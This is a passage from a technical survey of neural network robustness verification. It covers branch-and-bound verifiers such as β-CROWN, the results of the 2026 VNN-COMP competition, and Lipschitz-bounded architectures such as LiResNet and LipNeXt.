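A complete verifier continues past the negative bound at which an incomplete verifier stops, splitting the problem into cases until it can resolve each one. For a ReLU network, this process always ends because fixing the state of every ReLU leaves a linear problem. The number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU, so a practical verifier has to resolve large groups of cases at once.

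### Satisfiability and integer programming

The first complete verifiers adapted general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on satisfiability solving, in which a program searches for values that meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe an input that violates the specification, so if no values meet them, the specification holds. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and corrects the mismatches one by one. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only when repeated corrections fail. Its successor, Marabou, also accepts other functions made of straight pieces and can divide the cases among several processors.

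Mixed-integer programming expresses the same problem with switches. Take an unstable ReLU with output a, whose input z lies between l and u. The encoding adds a variable s that must be either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, and a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The conditions force a to equal z when s is 1 and to equal 0 when s is 0, so a solver can find the smallest margin exactly. If the solver drops the requirement that s be a whole number and lets it take any value between 0 and 1, the same four conditions describe the triangle relaxation. General solvers are too slow to solve the exact problem for large networks, though some leading verifiers still use this encoding for small ones.

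### Branch and bound

Most of the strongest verifiers now use branch and bound, which integer programming solvers also use internally, but they replace the general solver with fast bounds designed for neural networks. The method has four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves the case.
2. If the bound is negative, choose an unstable ReLU.
3. Split the case in two. In one half the ReLU's input is at least zero, so its output equals its input. In the other half the input is negative, so the output is zero.
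4. Bound each half in the same way, and keep splitting wherever the bound is still negative.

The two halves of a split cover every input, so the specification holds once every remaining case has a positive lower bound. Verifiers usually also run attacks, since a single counterexample ends the search. If a case has no unstable ReLUs left and its exact minimum is still negative, the input that produces the minimum is a real counterexample.

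The toy network from the previous section, y = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, needs only one split. The best lower bound from triangles was −0.25. The verifier splits on the sign of the input to ReLU(x), which divides the range at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y = 0.25 + x − x = 0.25. For x below 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so y = 0.25 + x − x = 0.25. The lower bound is 0.25 in both halves, which proves that y stays above 0.

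In larger networks, the splits form a tree with hundreds or thousands of cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, studied how the bound changes along each path from the root of this tree. The bound never fell from one split to the next on at least 97% of paths in four of their five networks, and on 72% in the fifth. Checking every case along a path is therefore often unnecessary. Their method splits several neurons at once, jumping ahead in doubling steps until the bound is positive, and then searches back for the first case on the path with a positive bound. On 500 problems, this method and a variant that predicts how far to jump reduced average running time by 17% to 30%.

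A verifier can split the range of an input instead of the sign of a neuron. This works well when a network has few inputs, such as the five that describe the aircraft's situation in ACAS Xu. An image has thousands of inputs, so halving the range of one pixel usually changes little.

### β-CROWN

Older branch-and-bound verifiers bounded each case with a linear programming solver. The solver can easily include a split by adding a condition such as z ≥ 0 as a constraint, but it is slow. CROWN is much faster, but it accepts only limits on the pixels, not conditions on hidden nodes.

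The toy network shows what this costs. Suppose the verifier splits on ReLU(x) but keeps the limits it computed earlier for ReLU(−x), as verifiers often do to save time. In the half where x ≥ 0, it replaces ReLU(x) with x and still uses the upper line (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). The result is

y ≥ −0.25 + x/2.

CROWN minimises this over the whole original range and gets −0.75, at x = −1. That input does not even belong to this half.

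Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved the problem with multipliers. Two of them, Huan Zhang and Zico Kolter, were at Carnegie Mellon. Their method subtracts βx from the right-hand side, where β is any number that is not negative. Wherever x ≥ 0, this can only lower the expression, so the bound remains valid in that half:

y ≥ −0.25 + (½ − β)x.

With β = ½, the x term disappears and the bound is −0.25 over the entire range, so values of x outside the half no longer lower it. The remaining gap comes from the outdated line for ReLU(−x), and splitting that ReLU too raises the bound to 0.25.

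In a deep network, every split ReLU has its own multiplier, β. When CROWN's backward pass reaches a ReLU that the verifier has fixed as active, β-CROWN adds −βz to the weighted sum of node values, and it adds +βz if the ReLU is fixed as inactive. The coefficients and constant it obtains at the pixels therefore depend on the multipliers. β-CROWN then follows the gradient of the bound to adjust the multipliers and slopes together, as α-CROWN does with the slopes alone, and it can stop after any step.

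Wang and colleagues proved that the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints, if both use the same limits l and u. They also proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete. When splits contradict each other, no input satisfies them all, and the bound can rise without limit as the multipliers grow. The verifier can then discard the case. Plain CROWN cannot detect the contradiction, so branch and bound with CROWN alone is incomplete.

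This design suits graphics processors because the backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which these processors do very quickly. The cases are also independent, so the verifier can bound many of them in one batch.

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems per network and a one-hour limit per problem. On the first network, an older verifier based on linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. β-CROWN took 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. It examined about 208,000 branches per problem, compared with about 1,000 for the older verifier, which is roughly 4,000 times as many per second. Much of the advantage comes from the hardware, because the older verifier ran on ordinary processors.

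The choice of which neuron to split also affects running time. A common rule is to estimate how much each split would improve the bound and split the neuron with the highest estimate. A better rule uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then computes the actual bounds for splitting each neuron on it. On the same network, switching to the better rule reduced β-CROWN's average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and nearly halved its running time.

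Branch and bound is useful even when it doesn't finish, since the lowest bound among the remaining cases is a valid bound for the whole problem. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN, stopped early in this way, with a verifier that computes one tight bound by semidefinite relaxation. On one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, the semidefinite method certified 43.4% of the images and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, which splits the problem into many cases and uses a looser bound that is quick to compute, certified 70.5% at about 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no verifier could have certified more than 76.5%.

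### Cutting planes and clipping

Integer programming solvers easily solved some problems that fast verifiers could not, sometimes without branching. Their advantage came from cutting planes. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that holds for every real behaviour of the network but rules out some of the false behaviours the relaxation allows. An example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the joint constraint that closed the toy network's gap in the preceding section. A cut can involve ReLU inputs, outputs and switches from any layers.

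Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, added such constraints to bound propagation, again with one multiplier for each. Zhang and Kolter were still at Carnegie Mellon. Their method, GCP-CROWN, generates the cuts on an ordinary processor, using an integer programming solver with branching switched off, while branch and bound runs on the graphics processor. It was the first method to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

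A verifier usually computes the limits l and u for the hidden nodes once and keeps them, because recomputing them after every split takes too long. As a result, the triangles stay wide even when a split has ruled out much of the input range. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced clipping, which updates the limits with little computation by using linear constraints that branch and bound produces anyway. Some of these constraints come from the splits, and others from the output bound m(x′) ≥ A·x′ + d. This bound proves the specification wherever its right-hand side is positive, so only inputs with A·x′ + d ≤ 0 still need checking.

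The simpler of their two methods, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of inputs until it just encloses the part that meets a constraint. For each pixel, the verifier uses a short formula to calculate how far that pixel can go when every other pixel has its most favourable value. It then recalculates the limits of all the hidden nodes from the smaller box, using stored linear bounds. In one example, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while a full recomputation could take 10 seconds. In the toy network, the split x ≥ 0 clips the range to between 0 and 1. The input to ReLU(−x) then lies between −1 and 0, so this ReLU is always inactive, and a single split is enough to get 0.25.

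Complete clipping directly computes tighter limits for each node. With one constraint, the limit depends on a single multiplier. Its graph against that multiplier is made of straight pieces that rise to a peak and then fall, and the peak is the best limit. The method finds the peak exactly by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. A leading commercial solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and had similar errors.

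At best, clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, but this is not typical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' estimate that clipping reduced both problem size and running time by over half for a set of networks used to prove controllers stable.

All of these methods are part of one tool, α,β-CROWN. The 2021 paper behind it came from Columbia, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern and the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhang has since moved to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he leads the tool's development with a student, Xiangru Zhong. All five *Clip-and-Verify* authors and every member of the 2026 competition team were at Illinois. Carnegie Mellon is no longer among the tool's listed institutions.

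### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, verification researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, on subjects including aircraft, databases, power grids, malware and images. An extended track had six more benchmarks, which fewer than half the participants had voted to include.

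The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earned 10 points, an unsolved instance earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. This kept a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances from dominating the result.

The table shows the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400. The last column includes counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

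| Place | Tool | Institution | Score | Solved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Illinois and others | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Paris-Saclay, CEA-List | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | TU Munich | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
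| 7 | Bright | Kent | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | Vanderbilt | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | New South Wales | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | Stony Brook | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | Independent | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the full 600 points to Vibecheck's 574 and PyRAT's 478. It had already won in several earlier years, including 2021, 2022 and 2025. In the regular track it received the full 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its one wrong answer came on SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

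NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from satisfiability solving, correctly solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence instances, but the penalty for its 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Without the penalty, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT. Agate finished last largely because a late software bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough measure of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple's developer built it as a baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The difference in proofs would be smaller on ordinary test images, because several benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can verify.

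### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came within about 65 points of first place and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they told the model what they wanted and it wrote the program. They also worked on nnenum, an older verifier from Bak's group, which finished eleventh. Bak helps organise the competition, but all the tools faced the same tests.

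Vibecheck combines established methods, including bound propagation, integer programming and adjustable slopes in the style of α-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators think may be new. Its result is strong evidence that an AI model can use years of published research to build a competitive verifier within weeks. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can invent better methods, since most of the methods Vibecheck uses already existed.

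### What the tools could not solve

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each within a time limit of just under two minutes. The instances cover the clear-of-conflict specification for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. Several tools also solved all 100 instances in a benchmark that encodes formulas from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, as networks. The formulas have up to 100 variables.

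α,β-CROWN left 209 instances in the regular track without a correct answer, and 190 of them came from five benchmarks on image classification:

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| CORA | 180 | 152 | 152 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 |

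The organisers credited ACT with proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, although it finished tenth overall and no other tool solved more than 123. This result needs confirmation, because the organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

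The last benchmark in the table uses networks trained to be provably robust, and its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks. One CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, both higher than the corresponding figures in the preceding section's table for that distance. A wider version has a clean accuracy of 85.4% but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The wider network may still be more robust, because the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images timed out. Faster verification could therefore raise certified accuracy substantially at 2/255 but hardly at all at 8/255.

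No tool proved any specification on a benchmark of traffic-sign networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and the other nine remain open. These networks round most of their internal values to +1 or −1, so their outputs can jump.

### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. It solved only 61.5% of the instances for the vision transformers, which had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Size clearly does not explain the difference, although the two benchmarks are not directly comparable because the transformer one excludes images that are easy to verify or attack.

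The number of unstable ReLUs is more informative, since only these need approximating. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that each unstable ReLU introduces imprecision, which compounds from layer to layer. A smaller perturbation set makes more ReLUs stable. Some of the VGGNet-16 specifications allow only one of the 150,528 input values to change, which can leave most of a very large network behaving linearly.

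Splitting a ReLU on its sign gives two linear pieces. A transformer, however, multiplies computed values together and applies softmax, which involves exponentials and division. Splitting the range of such a function makes each piece easier to approximate, but the pieces are still curved. α,β-CROWN handles them with an extension of branch and bound, which may need many splits for a single function.

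Small networks can be hard to verify when the specification covers a large region. One benchmark, whose network has only 275 parameters, tests whether a controller for a simulated drone is stable across a range of flight conditions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs, and no other tool proved any.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, rewrites a network so that some of its stable ReLUs become unstable but its outputs stay the same. The toy network similarly uses two unstable ReLUs to compute a constant. In the benchmark made with ReluSplitter, 96 of the 120 specifications are true. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 28 of them, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 96.

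## Networks with a limited rate of change

The best verifiers in the 2026 competition still ran out of time on many image classifiers, because they must analyze how an existing network behaves around each input. Another way to get certificates is to build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate. Certifying an image then takes one run of the network and one division.

That rate is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If f(x) is the list of scores and ‖·‖ is ℓ2 distance, then

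‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs.

### From a rate to a radius

Suppose L is 1. An attacker who moves an image by ε can move the list of scores by at most ε. The most damaging way to spend this is to lower the winning score and raise a rival's by the same amount. Each then changes by ε/√2, because (ε/√2)² + (ε/√2)² = ε², and the margin shrinks by 2ε/√2, or √2·ε. The answer therefore cannot change while the margin m(x) is larger than √2·ε. For any L, the certified radius is

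m(x) / (√2·L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.212. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. An image with that margin counts as certified at 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282). An ℓ2 distance of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness steps to one colour value, or about 0.65 of a step to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

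A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, they certified a radius of about 0.24.

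### Why multiplying layer constants gives loose bounds

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers use an upper bound. If one layer stretches a change by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair stretches it by at most 6. The product of all the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound for the whole network. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

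The product is often far too large. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. The toy network from the preceding sections always outputs 0.25, so its true constant is 0, but the product for its two layers of weights is √3 × √3 = 3.

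The excess can be very large in trained networks. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) computed a product of about 12 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With that bound, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin in the millions.

Orthogonal matrices solve much of this problem. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so it stretches no direction more than another. In a chain of orthogonal layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exactly 1, which is also the true Lipschitz constant of the chain.

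Scores that change too slowly also cause a problem, because the margin stays small even far from the class border. ReLUs contribute to this by erasing every change among negative values. Most of the networks below instead use MaxMin, which outputs each pair of values with the larger one first. Since it only reorders the values, small changes keep their full length.

Designers can impose the limit in the formula for a layer, in the training loss, or in the step that updates the weights. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have developed methods of all three kinds.

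### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, built the limit into the layer. Training adjusts an ordinary matrix B without restrictions. The layer computes A = B − Bᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and then applies the Cayley transform:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Q is orthogonal for any B. Its transpose is Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and I − A and I + A commute, so QᵀQ = I. The inverse of I + A always exists because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary or zero, so I + A cannot have an eigenvalue of zero. In two dimensions, with t and −t as the off-diagonal entries of A, Q is a rotation by twice the angle whose tangent is t. If t is ½, the entries of Q are 0.6 and ±0.8. A half-turn would need an infinite t, so the transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix.

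Most image classifiers use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture. Making the grid orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Writing the convolution as a single matrix is impractical, since the matrix for a 32 × 32 picture with 64 channels (numbers stored at each position) would have 65,536 rows. Trockman and Kolter used the Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves and preserves its length. In this form, a convolution splits into many small matrices, one per frequency, each with a row for every channel. They applied the Cayley transform to each small matrix and converted the result back into a picture. The method is exact if the convolution wraps around at the edges of the picture.

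On CIFAR-10, Trockman and Kolter's network had a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a certified accuracy of 59.2% at a perturbation radius of 36/255. The best earlier orthogonal convolution, BCOP, reached 58.3% in the same network. Some non-orthogonal layers that only keep the Lipschitz constant below 1 came within two points. Trockman and Kolter therefore suggested that controlling the constant may matter more than orthogonality. They could not improve certified accuracy with residual networks, and their layers took between half and four times as long to run as BCOP.

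### GloRo and the "not certified" class

Leino and colleagues imposed the limit through the training loss. Their GloRo networks, short for "globally robust", have an extra output, written ⊥, that means "not certified". If class j has the highest ordinary score, the score of ⊥ is

f_⊥(x) = max_{i≠j} (f_i(x) + ε·K_ij),

where K_ij is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_j − f_i. A change of size ε can close the gap between j and rival i by at most ε·K_ij. If f_j is higher than f_⊥, no rival can overtake it and the answer is certified. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥. The bound K_ij is the product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers, multiplied by the ℓ2 distance between the last layer's weights for the two classes. If those two sets of weights are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance is √2, as in the radius formula.

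No training image has ⊥ as its correct label, so an ordinary loss penalises every image that the network cannot certify. This lowers the bound on the network's rate of change during training. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 15.8 for a GloRo network and 12 million for the ordinary network. Leino and colleagues also searched for inputs where the scores changed quickly and found a rate of 11.0, so the bound was less than 1.5 times the true constant.

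GloRo networks also provide a guarantee over all inputs, which local robustness cannot do. With ε/2 in place of ε in the formula, if two inputs within ε of each other would receive different ordinary classes, the network returns ⊥ for at least one of them, meaning it gives no class. A strip of ⊥ outputs at least ε wide therefore separates the classes.

Leino and colleagues proved that using one constant for the whole input space need not reduce certified accuracy, even though a network could change slowly near real photographs and quickly elsewhere. If a classifier's local rates of change prove it robust within distance ε of each point in a finite set, any two of those points in different classes must be more than 2ε apart. A second classifier can then score inputs by their distance to a border midway between the classes. This score changes at the same rate everywhere, so one global constant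 certifies all the same points. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but training may not find it. On TinyImageNet, GloRo certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 36/255, and a later method with local bounds certified 23.4%.

On CIFAR-10, GloRo had a clean accuracy of 77.0% and a certified accuracy of 58.4%. The convex bound of Wong and colleagues certified 50.9%. GloRo took 0.4 seconds to certify the whole test set, while the convex bound took about 42 minutes.

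### LiResNet

Adding layers did not help these early networks. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has a constant of K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if a change in x produces a change in g(x) in the same direction, but two directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. With K = 1, twelve blocks have a bound of 2¹², or 4,096. If the two changes were perpendicular in every block, the original change would grow by a factor of at most (√2)¹², or 64.

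LiResNet uses blocks of the form x + Conv(x), with no non-linear function inside. Each block is equivalent to a single convolution, so one calculation gives a tight Lipschitz constant for the whole block. MaxMin functions between the blocks make the network non-linear. With 18 blocks on CIFAR-10, LiResNet had a certified accuracy of 66.6% at a radius of 36/255. An ordinary residual network of the same depth had 60.1%, and a plain convolutional one failed to train.

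They also changed the loss. The ⊥ score depends only on the strongest rival. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, that rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images early in training. Pushing one rival down could therefore undo earlier progress against another. The new loss, EMMA, raises the scores of all rivals at once, each by an amount that corresponds to the radius the network can already certify against it, up to a maximum radius of ε.

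These changes produced the first deterministic certificates for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. LiResNet had a clean accuracy of 45.6% and a certified accuracy of 35.0% at 36/255, and running certification on all 50,000 validation photographs took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing, the statistical alternative, had higher certified accuracy, but it needs so many runs per photograph that researchers usually tested it on only 500 photographs.

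### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to networks with up to 2 billion parameters. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal as training updates them, which avoids the computation that formulas such as the Cayley transform add to every training step. It also uses no convolutions, so it doesn't need the Fourier transforms that orthogonal convolutions require.

The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. An ordinary training step follows a straight line and leaves the surface. LipNeXt's optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. It then turns the rest into a skew-symmetric matrix Δ and updates the weight matrix X by

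X ← X·exp(Δ), where exp(Δ) = I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, so X stays on the surface. Computing it exactly is slow, but large networks train in small steps, for which a few terms of the power series are enough. The optimiser stops at the Δ² term if the size of Δ is below 0.05 and adds one or two more terms for larger steps. In two dimensions, stopping there for a step of size 0.05 lengthens vectors by about one part in five million.

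These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the optimiser replaces every X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. At regular intervals, it also goes back several steps and repeats only half of their combined movement, which steadies training. It halves the movement rather than averaging the old and new matrices because the average would not stay orthogonal. For example, averaging a quarter-turn to the left and a quarter-turn to the right gives a matrix of zeros. Removing either safeguard lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 by slightly less than one percentage point.

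The network still has to combine information from neighbouring positions in the picture. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if one of its weights is 1 or −1 and all the others are zero. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts, which have no weights to learn. One sixteenth of the channels move one position to the left, equal shares move right, up and down, and the remaining three quarters stay in place. Without any shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%, perhaps because the network lost information about the original positions.

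A full block computes

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here X is the block's input, p is a learned pattern that marks each position, S is the shift, and b is a list of constants. R and M are learned orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. R makes each block shift a different combination of channels, and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards. The function σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. None of these operations can lengthen a change. Finally, the network takes the square root of the sum of squares across positions in each channel, which cannot lengthen a change either.

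LipNeXt trains stably with low-precision numbers, although rounding can affect the certificates. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt network with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, its closest rival, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

### How LipNeXt compares with BRONet

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, developed BRONet at National Taiwan University. Its weight matrices have the form

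W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is orthogonal. V can have few columns, so the matrix to invert is small. BRONet applies the formula separately at each frequency, as Trockman and Kolter did with theirs. Its loss gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, because a network with a limited constant cannot enlarge every margin at once.

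The table shows ImageNet results in per cent. "Generated" means that training included images from a generative model. The LipNeXt figures for the two radii come from separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 0.1 billion | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
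| BRONet | under 0.1 billion | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | under 0.1 billion | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's. When BRONet is trained with generated images, it comes within half a point of LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt has a larger lead over this BRONet in clean accuracy, at 4.7 points. At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, but LiResNet is the only competing model compared at that radius.

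On CIFAR-10 the results are:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
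| LipNeXt | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Among networks trained without generated images, AOL, an older design with almost orthogonal layers, has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than that of BRONet or the smaller LipNeXt. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small training set. Generated images solve this problem and raise BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points, much more than the difference between BRONet and a LipNeXt of similar size. However, Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's finding that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows only with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so the gains from more data diminish.

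The choice of orthogonal layer seems to matter less than the rest of the network's design and training. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same general design, trained with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the 2021 Cayley layer reached 77.7%.

### Does size help?

Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt in different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes, at radius 1. Width is the number of channels.

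| Layers | Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 32 | 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 32 | 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Certified accuracy rose with width throughout the range tested, but adding layers beyond 64 barely improved it. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplied the number of parameters by about 16 and added 7.1 points of certified accuracy, or roughly 1.8 points per doubling of the parameters.

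In another test, they kept the total at 1 billion parameters and varied the depth and width. Certified accuracy was highest with 32 layers, at 30.0%, compared with 28.6% for 8 layers and 28.9% for 128. These small differences call for caution, because the 128-layer network has the same depth and width as the one in the last row of the table, where certified accuracy is 26.8%.

### The gap between clean and certified accuracy

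At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly but certifies 41.2%. For the 15.8% that it classifies correctly but can't certify, the margin is too small, either because adversarial examples exist within the radius or because the scores change more slowly than the limit allows. Attacks reduced the accuracy of Trockman and Kolter's CIFAR-10 network to 65.1%, so about 10 points of its 16-point gap came from real weaknesses and at most 6 from loose certificates.

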